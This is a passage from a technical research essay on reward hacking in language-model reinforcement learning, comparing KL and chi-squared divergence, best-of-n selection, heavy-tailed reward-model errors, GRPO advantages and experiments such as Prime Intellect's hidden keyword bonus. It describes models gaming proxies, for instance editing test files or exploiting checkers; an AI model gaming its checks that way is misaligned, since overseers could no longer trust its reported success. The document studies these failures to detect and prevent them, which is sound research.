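In that case, a slack measure could still put an upper bound on how far any exploit has spread. For example, if training has moved the policy by 1 nat on a prompt, an unknown exploit that started in 0.1% of answers can have reached at most 22%. If checking a sample of answers shows that honest success has risen from 20% to 60%, that rise accounts for part of the movement, and the bound falls to about 13%. The calculation requires an assumption about how rare the exploit was before training, but not about what it is. In practice, harmless drift over a long answer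 can be many times larger than 1 nat, and the bound then rules out very little.

A developer could also use the honest success rate to decide which prompts to inspect. If an unknown exploit works equally well on every prompt, as editing a test file might, ln(h/p) is highest where p is lowest. The developer could rank the prompts without knowing h and start with the hardest, where slack is smallest. In CHERRL, though, this ranking would have been the same for all four planted features, including the one that never took hold.

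## Whether equal bits mean equal pressure: best-of-n, reinforcement learning and heavy-tailed errors

Slack can be compared across methods and tasks only if a nat of KL divergence carries a similar risk in each. Gao and colleagues doubted that this holds across methods, because reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n. Best-of-n is easier to start with because its divergence has a formula.

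### Counting draws in bits

By the simplest count, best-of-n applies log₂ n bits of optimization, so best-of-16 applies 4 bits, or 2.77 nats. This would be exact if best-of-16 always returned an answer from the top sixteenth of the reference policy's answers, but it does so only 64% of the time.

For a better count, let u be the share of the reference policy's answers that score below a given answer. A single draw is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has to beat n−1 others, so its u has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density. Since ln u averages −1/n for the best of n draws,

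KL = ln n − (n−1)/n

For best-of-16 this gives 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits. As n grows, the result settles at about one nat below ln n.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that this formula is an upper bound on the true divergence, though many researchers have treated it as exact. In the paper's simplest example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and one scores higher than the other. With enough draws, best-of-n almost always returns the higher-scoring answer. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

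The formula is nearly exact if no two answers have the same score and the model rarely gives the same answer twice in n draws. If every answer has a probability of at most δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ nats. For best-of-16, if every answer has a probability below one in a million, the error is under 0.0005 nats.

A pass/fail check violates the first condition however long the answers are, because every passing answer gets the same score. Suppose the reference policy passes 20% of the time and best-of-n breaks ties at random. Best-of-16 fails only if all 16 draws fail, which has a probability of 0.8¹⁶, or 2.8%, so it passes 97.2% of the time. Random tie-breaking also preserves the relative probabilities within the passing answers and within the failing ones. Best-of-n therefore reaches its pass rate with exactly the required divergence:

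0.972 × ln(0.972/0.20) + 0.028 × ln(0.028/0.80) ≈ 1.44 nats

The same calculation for other numbers of draws gives the following values.

| Draws | Pass rate | Divergence from the formula | True divergence | Apparent slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59.0% | 0.64 nats | 0.36 nats | 0.27 nats |
| 16 | 97.2% | 1.84 nats | 1.44 nats | 0.39 nats |
| 100 | almost 100% | 3.62 nats | 1.61 nats | 2.01 nats |
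| 1,000 | almost 100% | 5.91 nats | 1.61 nats | 4.30 nats |

The slack in the last column isn't real. The true divergence can't exceed −ln 0.20, or 1.61 nats, because once best-of-n nearly always passes, further draws change almost nothing. A developer who used the formula would wrongly conclude that slack keeps growing with n.

Beirami and colleagues also propose an estimator based on the selected answer's probability under the reference policy, but it would not help here. A single long program has a tiny probability, even if passing programs are common as a group, so the estimator would return almost the same value as the formula. Replacing that probability with the 20% pass rate gives 1.49 nats for best-of-16, much closer to the true 1.44.

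### Efficient selection can still select exploits

Best-of-n also uses KL divergence efficiently when every answer has a different score. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) measures performance by win rate, the probability that an answer from the new policy scores at least as high as one from the reference policy. Best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n+1), or 80% with four draws. The paper derives the highest win rate any policy could reach at the same KL divergence, and best-of-n comes within one percentage point of it for every n.

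If the score is a flawed proxy, the result means that best-of-n raises the proxy score efficiently, which may or may not help with the task. How often best-of-n returns an exploit depends on how the proxy ranks it. Suppose the reference policy solves a task honestly 20% of the time and uses an exploit 0.1% of the time, and a developer draws 1,000 answers. If the proxy is a pass/fail check that the exploit also passes, the exploit makes up about 0.5% of passing answers, so best-of-1,000 returns it about 0.5% of the time. If the proxy scores the exploit above every honest answer, best-of-1,000 returns it whenever it appears in the batch, which happens about 63% of the time.

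Both cases count as 10 bits by the number of draws, but the true KL divergence is 1.60 nats in the first and 4.30 nats in the second. These figures assume that the proxy gives all honest solutions one score and all failures another.

### Changes that don't affect the score

The KL divergence between two policies, split earlier by successes and failures, can be split by any score. One part is the divergence between the two policies' score distributions, and the other is the average divergence among answers with the same score. The second part is zero for best-of-n with random tie-breaking. Reinforcement learning usually adds some, for example by changing the length, wording or style of answers.

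This may partly explain the extra divergence in Gao's experiments, and why best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked more alike when compared by proxy score. A fairer comparison would use only the divergence between score distributions. But the remaining divergence isn't always harmless, since two answers with the same proxy score can have different gold rewards.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch found a related problem in a dialogue experiment. They trained a model to imitate best-of-8 and compared it with models trained by other methods. At similar win rates, the other models had changed the length of their answers much more, but the estimated KL divergence did not reflect this variation. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch also point out that KL is hard to estimate from a finite sample. If training penalizes an estimate of KL, the policy may learn to exploit the estimate's errors.

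### When errors have heavy tails

Even an accurately measured divergence doesn't determine how much harm a policy does. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy score as the true value plus an error, and shows that the result of optimization depends on how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so the normal distribution is light-tailed.

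As an example of a heavy tail, suppose that under the reference policy the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1, and that errors are independent of true values. A new policy behaves like the reference most of the time but occasionally gives an answer with a very large error. The last column of the table shows the largest possible rise in average error at the same divergence if errors were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

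| Errors the policy seeks out | Share under the reference | Share under the new policy | KL divergence | Rise in average proxy score | Largest rise with normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1% | 0.15 nats | 15 | 0.55 |
| Above 1 million | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.01% | 0.003 nats | 150 | 0.08 |
| Above 1 billion | 1 in 10²⁷ | 0.0001% | 0.00005 nats | 1,500 | 0.01 |

With each row, the proxy score rises tenfold while the divergence approaches zero. The true value never improves, because the policy favours answers only for the errors in their proxy scores. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist whenever the proxy score is heavy-tailed with a finite mean. If the proxy score is light-tailed, a small divergence allows only a small rise in the score.

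The outcome is much better if true values and errors are both normal and independent. With equal spreads, half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in true value. A policy that raises the proxy score as much as possible within 2 nats raises the true value by 1.4 standard deviations, and more optimization keeps raising it.

The paper also studies what happens if one simply selects answers above a proxy threshold and keeps raising the threshold. True value returns to its original average if three conditions hold:

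- The errors are independent of true values.
- The error distribution is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed.
- Very high true values are sufficiently rarer than very large errors.

If the error tail instead falls faster than any exponential, and true value is independent of error and has no upper limit, the average true value rises without limit. The outcomes differ because an extreme sum of two light-tailed quantities usually comes from both being fairly large, whereas with a heavy-tailed error it usually comes from a single enormous error.

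Kwa and colleagues call the bad outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The name overstates the result, since the policy ends up no better than the reference, but not worse. Training also won't necessarily find these low-divergence policies, because an answer that appears once in a billion draws is unlikely to turn up. Kwa and colleagues think KL-penalized training would more likely raise both the proxy and the divergence.

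This also cannot happen with a pass/fail check, where Wahi's limit still makes a very small divergence safe. The limit gives no protection in the heavy-tailed example because errors there have no upper bound.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, then used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random text and Starling's on Llama's text looked roughly normally distributed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random text were heavy-tailed, but random text is less like what a language model would write.

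Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one they found was so improbable under Llama that using it in 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. By contrast, 0.15 nats gave a rise of 15 in the heavy-tailed example. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it can't rule out a heavy tail.

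If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, the theory predicts that true value will not decline, yet Gao and colleagues observed a decline. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors in real reward models depend on the true value, and give an example in which true value is standard normal. The error is normal with a variance of 4 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is unbiased and its errors are light-tailed, but nearly all extreme scores come from mediocre answers with large errors. The paper says that the average true value of the selected answers approaches 0 as selection increases. It actually approaches 1, because answers near the top of that range need slightly less error to reach a high score. With either limit, further selection eventually stops helping, whereas it would keep helping if every answer had errors of variance 4.

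*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to best-of-n. If errors are normal but their spread depends on the true reward, then with enough draws best-of-n converges on the level of true reward where errors are most spread out. If the worst answers have the most variable scores, best-of-n can do worse than random selection. In the paper's simulations of this case, more draws could do harm even when the proxy's overall ranking accuracy was as high as 0.828.

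The same paper tests independent errors with up to 512 draws and a true reward that has an upper limit. The true reward improved steadily with normal errors and plateaued with exponential-tailed errors. With heavy-tailed errors from Student's t-distribution, it rose and then fell when the distribution had 6 or fewer degrees of freedom (fewer means heavier tails). With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 draws, though in theory it must eventually return to its starting average. An experiment with a limited number of draws can therefore miss a heavy tail.

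### Chi-squared divergence and coverage

KL divergence is cheap in the heavy-tailed example because it grows only with the logarithm of how much the policy raises an answer's probability. Chi-squared divergence uses the ratio of probabilities itself:

χ²(π‖π₀) = average of π/π₀ under the new policy − 1

For the three policies in the heavy-tailed example, the chi-squared divergence (χ²) is about 10⁵, 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵, so it rises while KL divergence falls. The average error can rise by at most √χ² times the error's standard deviation under the reference policy. This limit also applies to heavy-tailed errors with a finite standard deviation.

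Chi-squared divergence also distinguishes best-of-n from reinforcement learning. Best-of-n never multiplies an answer's probability by more than n. Assuming no ties, best-of-2 has a KL divergence of 0.19 nats, and it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion exploit to at most two in a billion. A policy with different weights, such as one trained by reinforcement learning, could use the same exploit in 1% of its answers at a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. The chi-squared divergence of best-of-n, again without ties, is (n−1)²/(2n−1), or roughly n/2 for large n. Going from 100 draws to 1,000 therefore adds only 2.3 nats of KL divergence but multiplies the chi-squared divergence by about ten.

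Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use chi-squared divergence to guarantee a gain in true reward. Suppose the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the reference policy. If optimization raises the average proxy reward by g standard deviations, then

rise in true reward, in standard deviations ≥ (g − √((1−r²)χ²))/r

This guarantee depends on a kind of slack, which is how far the policy's chi-squared divergence exceeds the minimum needed for its gain in the proxy. Raising the proxy by g standard deviations requires a divergence of at least g². If the policy achieves that gain with the minimum divergence, the bound guarantees an improvement in true reward for any positive correlation between the proxy and true reward. With a correlation of 0.8, the guarantee holds until χ² reaches about 2.8 times the minimum, but with a correlation of 0.3 it holds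 only to about 1.1 times. Movement that doesn't raise the proxy therefore weakens the guarantee, and a worse proxy leaves less room for such movement. This slack is measured against the gain in the proxy, whereas the slack hypothesis measures slack against the honest task.

An improvement in true reward does not rule out gaming. In the earlier case where honest success and an exploit each start at 0.1%, a policy that always passes with no slack has a far higher true reward than before, but it cheats half the time. This policy would not count as reward hacking under the definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which requires true reward to fall below the reference policy's.

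Their experiments give modest support for replacing KL with chi-squared divergence. For a language model trained on a learned reward, the true reward was 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with a KL penalty, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 with no penalty. The difference of 0.13 between the two penalties is smaller than the standard deviation across KL runs, which was 0.27.

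In a simulation of insulin dosing, the results depended more on which changes were penalized than on which divergence measured them. Penalizing changes in the policy's individual actions gave slightly worse results than the reference policy, because small changes in dosing added up to very different glucose levels. Penalizing changes in how often the policy reached each state and took each action there reduced losses by about a third compared with the reference. Both results held with either divergence. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they can differ for an agent that takes many steps.

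In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) use coverage, which equals chi-squared divergence plus one, to compare a policy that gives very good answers with the reference policy. When coverage is high, the reference policy rarely gives those answers, so best-of-n needs many draws to find them. More draws also increase the risk from errors in the proxy, roughly in proportion to √n in their bound. They prove that best-of-n can't always balance finding good answers against this risk well, even with the ideal n.

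Huang and colleagues' alternative draws a batch of answers and picks one at random, with weights that rise linearly with the proxy score above a cutoff. A separate parameter limits how much the weights can favour any answer, so drawing more answers doesn't strengthen the selection. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the alternative kept its gains. They acknowledge that best-of-n may be enough in some cases if one can choose n well.

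Stronger protection can also give up useful gains. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) found that this chi-squared method stopped improving early in tests with up to 1,024 draws. Their own method mixes KL and chi-squared regularization for each prompt, based on the highest proxy scores in the batch. It reached higher true rewards without the later decline seen in best-of-n. However, Hsu and colleagues use "heavy tail" to mean that many answers score close to the maximum of a bounded proxy, so their results don't test the unlimited errors that Kwa and colleagues describe.

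### The same number of draws on different tasks

Gui, Shao and colleagues tested more directly whether equal selection is equally risky across tasks. They used public data with 32 answers to each prompt, covering 13 reward models on each of five tasks, or 65 model-task pairs. Best-of-32 has a divergence of at most 2.5 nats in every pair. The top-scoring eighth of answers was less accurate than the average answer in six pairs, all on MBPP+, a set of programming problems.

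From the second draw onward, best-of-n with three of those reward models did worse than a single random answer. By 32 draws, accuracy had fallen by 16.5 percentage points with Starling-7B, 17.1 with InternLM2-7B and 7.6 with Nemotron-340B. Starling-7B appears to be the reward model, or a close relative of it, whose scores looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues. A light-tailed overall score distribution evidently doesn't guarantee that the highest-scoring programs are correct.

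The useful amount of selection can change even when the task and the answers stay the same. In a maths experiment, the Tulu-3 8B reward model scored the same 256 answers per problem with and without the question. With the question, accuracy was highest at 64 draws and showed no clear decline afterward. Without it, accuracy peaked at 4 draws and had fallen by 6 percentage points at 256. (The missing question may not be the cause. Replacing the question with a placeholder did not reproduce the failure, so the different chat format may have confused the reward model.)

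The team then tested which measures could identify cases where limiting the number of draws would help. For each pair, they used half of the prompts to choose a limit and the other half to check the result. The accuracy of the top-scoring answers ranked a case that benefited above one that did not 98% of the time, and the reward model's overall ranking accuracy did so 97% of the time. The spread of the reward model's highest scores, which can be measured without knowing which answers are correct, did so only 36% of the time, worse than chance. Only 9 of the 130 halves clearly benefited, so these comparisons rest on few cases.

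KL divergence is a reasonable basis for comparing methods on one task if they start from the same reference policy and researchers separate the divergence in scores from the rest. For best-of-n, they also have to account for ties. To compare tasks, they need to know how reliable the proxy is among the answers that optimization favours, because the same 2.5 nats can improve accuracy on a maths task and reduce it on a programming task. Correct labels for a sample of prompts can provide some of this information. In the six pairs where the top-scoring answers were worse than average, a limit chosen on half the prompts raised accuracy on the other half by 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32.

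## Whether room left to improve predicts gaming during training

Success-rate headroom, or one minus the current success rate, is the easiest of the candidate measures to obtain, because developers already record how often a model passes each training prompt. It is less clear whether low or high headroom should predict gaming. If excess optimization causes gaming, it should start when training continues after headroom runs out, because the model has no honest improvement left to make. Gaming should instead start where headroom is large if difficulty causes it, because the model mostly fails there and an exploit may be the only way to earn reward.

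### What a solved prompt contributes under GRPO

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer earns the same reward. With a pass/fail check and 16 answers that each pass with probability p, the chance of such a group is

p¹⁶ + (1−p)¹⁶

That is 2.8% of groups at a success rate of 0.20, 18.5% at 0.90 and 85% at 0.99. Once the model has solved a prompt, the prompt therefore mostly drops out of training without anyone removing it.

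Suppose that one of the 16 answers is an exploit that passes. If m answers pass in total, GRPO gives each passing answer a score, called its advantage, of √((16−m)/m). The exploit's advantage is √15, or 3.87, if the other 15 answers all fail, 0.48 if 12 of them pass honestly, and zero if all 15 do. The last column of the table shows the exploit's advantage averaged over the possible results for the other 15 answers.

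| Honest success rate | Groups with no signal before an exploit appears | Average advantage of a single exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 3.70 |
| 20% | 2.8% | 1.88 |
| 50% | under 0.01% | 0.97 |
| 90% | 18.5% | 0.28 |
| 99% | 85% | 0.04 |

Very hard and very easy prompts provide no training signal equally often, but a newly found exploit gets about a hundred times more advantage on a very hard prompt than on a very easy one.

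*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the size of a prompt's total update is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards, which is √(m(G−m))/G when m of G answers pass. The update is largest when half the answers pass. If one answer passes through an exploit and the other 15 fail, the update is about half that size, but all of the push toward passing answers goes to the exploit. *ThinkPrior* (2026) shows that the squared advantages add up to the same total in every group with both passing and failing answers. The lone exploit accounts for about 94% of that total, while an exploit in a group with 12 honest passes and three failures accounts for 1.4%.

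Some variants of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation. The exploit's advantage is then 0.94 when the other 15 attempts fail and 0.19 when 12 of them pass honestly, a fivefold difference instead of an eightfold one. Difficulty therefore still affects exploits without the division, but less strongly. Bay and Yearick estimate from the solve rates of 215,608 maths problems that the division raises very easy and very hard prompts' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%.

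Solved prompts can still affect training. If one answer in 16 fails, it gets an advantage of −3.87 and each of the others gets 0.26. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) reports that as training raises accuracy, most advantages shrink toward zero while the few remaining failures get large negative ones. *MCPO* (2026) describes drift on prompts the model has already mastered, where GRPO's weight falls to zero. This drift adds to KL divergence, and so to measured slack, even when no exploit is rewarded.

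Training on solved prompts also doesn't discourage an exploit learned on other prompts. Suppose editing the test file works on every prompt, and training has reinforced it on the hard ones. The behavior can spread to solved prompts because the same network handles both. Editing the test and solving the problem honestly both earn a reward of 1 there, so GRPO doesn't reinforce one over the other. Gaming could therefore become common on easy prompts even though it began on hard ones, so the prompts where a developer sees gaming are only weak evidence of where it began.

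With pass/fail rewards, then, the mechanism favours the difficulty view. More training steps on a saturated prompt apply very little optimization, so the pressure described by the slack hypothesis is mostly absent.

### Rewards that keep varying

The result changes if correct answers can still earn different rewards. Suppose all 16 answers pass and earn 1, but one earns an extra 0.01 for an irrelevant feature, such as a flattering closing line. The group's standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it gives that answer an advantage of 3.87, the same as a lone exploit would get among 15 failures. If eight answers pass and eight fail, the same bonus raises a passing answer's advantage only from about 1.00 to 1.02.

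So a flaw too small to matter on a half-solved prompt can dominate the training signal on a solved one. *ExpThink* (2026) uses the same effect deliberately. It trains models to reason correctly and briefly, with an advantage that shrinks as more answers in a group are correct. The reward for brevity is a small part of the advantage on hard prompts and the dominant signal on easy ones. A flaw in a grader could gain influence in the same way.

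GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards also magnifies random noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a minimum error for GRPO's estimate of a prompt's update, and this minimum doubles when the variance of the prompt's rewards halves. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) finds that leaving out the division improves results with noisy reward-model scores but makes little difference on maths problems with pass/fail rewards.

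*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a recommendation model rewarded by the share of responders who named the same item. A match with one of 40 responders can get the same advantage as a match with all 40, though the paper treats this amplification as a worst case. In one run, KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. A second model trained without trouble once the method controlled the length of its answers.

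Noise has no consistent direction, though, so it mostly moves the policy at random. Gaming develops only if the grader repeatedly rewards the same mistaken feature. Reward models often do this. Gao and colleagues, for example, described reward models that gave higher scores to longer answers. Reward model scores also have no fixed maximum, so a prompt never counts as solved and headroom has no clear definition.

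### Prime Intellect's keyword experiments

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports an experiment that varies headroom while keeping the exploit fixed. Prime Intellect, a company that offers hosted reinforcement learning, trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 100 steps on short writing tasks with rules that a program can check. One prompt asks for a response about the benefits of exercise, with nine rules such as using no commas and writing exactly five sentences. The reward also included a hidden bonus for a word unrelated to the task, such as "silver":

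reward = (1 − w) × score on the rules + w × (1 if the word appears, otherwise 0)

The prompt never mentioned the bonus. The team kept both the same and changed only how the rules counted toward the score.

| How the rules counted | Score on the rules during training | Step at which half the answers earned the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Every rule must pass | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
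| Any one rule is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all nine rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

Gaming came soonest when the model couldn't improve its score on the rules at all, next when the score was already perfect, and latest when the model could improve gradually. The first result fits the difficulty view and the second fits the slack hypothesis, so headroom alone would not have predicted this order.

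Prime Intellect concludes that "reward hacking is a dynamics problem". It argues that each training step contains a limited amount of learning signal, which is split between the rules and the hidden word. If every answer gets the same score on the rules, because they all succeed or all fail, the whole signal goes to the hidden word.

This account also assumes that something rescales the total signal, such as dividing by the group's standard deviation or using an optimizer that adjusts step sizes to recent gradients. The gradient of a sum of two rewards is the sum of their gradients, so without rescaling, a strong signal from the rules doesn't weaken the signal from the bonus. How strongly the two signals compete should therefore depend on settings that have nothing to do with the task.

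The saturated runs are also a special case because an answer could earn the bonus on top of a perfect score on the rules. The combined reward could still rise even though the score on the rules could not. If the hidden word had only been another way to pass, using it would have given no advantage in runs with a perfect score. These results apply better to scores that add up several components than to a coding task with a single pass/fail test.

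Prime Intellect reports only one figure for each way of counting the rules, so small gaps are hard to interpret. The two runs with gradual improvement are 19 steps apart, but the slower of the two saturated runs is only 7 steps from the faster gradual run. All five runs reached 50%, so changing the rules affected how soon the model gamed the score, not whether it did.

The rarity of the exploit made a larger difference. In another set of runs, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest with no rules to follow, and the team rewarded a different word in each run. "Forgotten", which 7.81% of the untrained model's stories contained, reached half of the answers in 11 steps. "Copper", at 0.31%, took 45 steps, and "Tuesday", at 0.16%, had reached 47.7% when training stopped at step 100. (All the published starting rates are multiples of 1 in 640, so the figure for "Tuesday" may come from a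 single story.)

The team banned words containing the letter v so that any answer with "silver" in it would break a rule, but gaming increased. Prime Intellect's explanation is that the ban also excluded many ordinary words, so the score on the rules stopped rising sooner. A 3-billion-parameter model given no special instructions began gaming at step 66, compared with step 64 for the 1-billion-parameter model. If spare capacity were the main cause of gaming, the larger model should have started clearly earlier.

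### Easier training sets

A developer can also change headroom by choosing easier or harder problems. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a loophole. When the model initially solved about half the problems, 60% of unmonitored runs ended up gaming the tests, compared with 100% when it initially solved a fifth. Gaming also started about 70 steps later on average in the easier set.

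The slack hypothesis predicts the reverse, with more gaming on easier problems, because the same training leaves more slack on them. The way GRPO calculates advantage may explain the discrepancy, since an exploit gains less advantage when more attempts in its group pass honestly. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) similarly reports that finished models use shortcuts more as tasks get more complex. Deng and colleagues also found that gaming began earlier when training went from easy problems to hard ones than under many other orderings, perhaps because this ordering concentrates the hard prompts late in training, and few honest passes on those prompts reduce an exploit's advantage.

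However, a model that fails half the time on a set of prompts still has plenty of room to improve. The slack hypothesis concerns what happens after a model has nearly finished learning, so testing it requires prompts that the model already solves almost every time.

### Restoring the signal on solved prompts

In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters only on such prompts. From a set of maths problems, they kept about 4,300 for which all eight of a model's sampled answers were correct, then looked for ways to make GRPO learn from them. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks of maths, reasoning and instruction following.

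| Training on solved problems | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| Standard GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Two deliberately wrong answers in each group of eight | 31.53 | 41.22 |
| A reward model's score added to the reward | 29.62 | 40.24 |
| Three imaginary zero rewards added to each group | 30.70 | 35.87 |

Standard GRPO still improved both models a little. One likely reason is that a model can get eight correct answers on a problem without solving it reliably. A model with a 90% success rate gets all eight right 43% of the time, so the models probably still had room to improve on some of these problems.

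In the most successful method, the team produced wrong answers by asking the model itself to solve the problem with a plausible misconception. Replacing only the final number in a correct solution lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score to 33.38, below that of the untrained model. What the model learns from the restored signal evidently matters more than whether it has one.

Adding imaginary zeros comes closest to applying pure excess optimization pressure. The zeros lower the group's average reward, so every correct answer gets a positive advantage, but they give no information about which correct answer is better. With eight zeros added to each group of eight, the larger model's average score fell to 32.36, more than three points below where it started. More optimization on solved problems can therefore do harm. But nothing in the results suggests that the model was exploiting the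 answer checker, and a loss of general ability would produce the same kind of drop.

Yang and colleagues measured benchmark accuracy rather than gaming. Accuracy could reveal general damage, but not whether a model had learned a particular exploit. The version with the reward model would make a good test of the slack hypothesis, since it combines solved problems with a flawed score that can still rise. It improved on standard GRPO for both models, which is mild evidence against the idea that optimizing such a score soon does harm. But training lasted only about 67 steps (two passes through 4,300 problems in batches of 128), and the planted flaws in CHERRL took between 68 and 478 steps to spread.

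### Putting a ceiling on the reward

Researchers in reinforcement learning from human feedback have come closer to a direct test by setting a limit beyond which a better proxy score adds little or no reward. This limit should cause gaming if gaming begins when training continues after headroom runs out, but prevent it if gaming comes from the pressure to keep raising the proxy.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained Gemma2-2B with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO uses a second network, called the critic, to predict rewards, whereas GRPO uses the group's average reward. Without a cap, the reward model's score kept rising while the answers got much worse. Capping the score at 5 reduced this problem, as did a stronger KL penalty.

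Their preferred method compares each answer's score with the scores of reference answers to the same prompt and passes the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1. An answer that matches the reference score gets a reward of 0.5, and one that scores 2 points higher gets 0.88. Going from 4 points above the reference to 6 adds only 0.016. The team compared this method with several other changes to the reward. The last column shows the length-adjusted rate at which another language model preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's after one pass through the data.

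| Change to the reward | Is there a ceiling? | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.1% |
| Standardize by the running average and spread | No | 0.03% |
| Clip to within one standard deviation of the running average | Yes, but it moves with the scores | 0.0% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | Yes | 47.6% |
| Rescale between the lowest and highest scores so far | Yes, but the scale moves with the scores | 67.0% |
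| Sigmoid of the difference from reference answers | Yes | 70.8% |

Methods with a fixed ceiling did much better than methods with no ceiling. Clipping may have failed because its limit rises along with the scores, so the model can always gain more reward. But rescaling by the lowest and highest scores also uses a moving scale, and it worked almost as well as the sigmoid. The logarithm of a sigmoid has a fixed ceiling, yet Fu and colleagues found that it did not stop quality from falling as the proxy rose. A ceiling seems to help, but it does not fully explain which methods succeed.

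With the sigmoid, quality was still high when the training reward levelled off, and it stayed high throughout a second pass over the data. This goes against the prediction that gaming starts once headroom runs out. The slack hypothesis can still be defended, because a ceiling also limits how much optimization the model receives, which could explain why gaming fell. That explanation supports the broader view that excess pressure causes gaming, but it makes low headroom a poor warning sign, because using up the available reward removed the pressure in these runs.

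One of the team's variants behaved more as the slack hypothesis predicts. It used a steeper, shifted sigmoid, so the reward hardly rose at first, then climbed sharply and levelled off abruptly. Gaming appeared later in training. But this reward rose fastest around a score of 3, where the ordinary sigmoid has already reached 0.95, so the gaming may have come from the strong incentive to raise scores in that range rather than from continued training after saturation.

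Fu and colleagues attribute much of the sigmoid's benefit to its effect on the critic, which has trouble predicting very large rewards and can then cause erratic updates. As evidence, they note that the sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. But GRPO also divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which could also explain the smaller benefit. Answers that score 4 and 5 points above the reference earn 0.982 and 0.993 after the sigmoid, and the division magnifies that small difference again. Under GRPO, a gradual ceiling would then remove much less of the pressure to keep raising the score than it would under PPO. Comparing GRPO with and without the division would help separate the two explanations.

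The results also varied by model. On a second dataset, Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B all gamed the unshaped reward, but Qwen3-4B-Base showed no clear collapse. These experiments tested the effect of a ceiling on the proxy, but none measured how hard the prompts were for each model, so they don't show whether the turning point depends on what the task requires.

### Headroom that gaming has used up

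Whether low headroom is a good or bad sign therefore depends on the reward. With a pass/fail check, an exploit gains little when headroom is low, and the prompts to watch are the ones the model mostly fails. With a separate bonus for the exploit, as in Prime Intellect's runs, both low and high headroom are risky. With an unbounded reward model, a developer can't calculate headroom without defining success some other way.

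Headroom is also hard to measure, because developers usually calculate the success rate from the proxy, which counts exploits as successes. Suppose a model solves 5% of problems honestly and learns to cheat on another 90%. Its measured success rate is 95%, so headroom appears to have fallen from 95% to 5%, although the model's ability to do the task hasn't changed. A plot of gaming against measured headroom would show that gaming is most common when headroom is low, as the slack hypothesis predicts, but only because gaming had lowered the measured figure.

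*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model trained to answer questions about charts was rewarded only for the format of its answers. Its reward rose to 4.7 times the starting value, while its accuracy rose to only 1.1 times. Wahi adds that true performance may start to fall before the proxy levels off, so waiting for the training curve to flatten can mean stopping too late.

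*Predictable GRPO* (2026) suggests comparing the training reward with the reward on held-out prompts. It rescales each reward to run from its starting value to its plateau, and treats a held-out reward that lags behind the training reward as a sign of gaming. With groups of four answers, two of its models showed this pattern throughout training. The comparison can miss an exploit that works on every prompt, because a faulty checker used for both sets of prompts would reward it on both. Ordinary overfitting can also produce a lag without any exploit.

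Measuring honest success before training, on a version of the task with known exploits removed, avoids counting gaming as progress. But this gives one fixed number for each prompt, so it can't show when gaming will begin.

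## Whether compute spent after solving a task signals gaming

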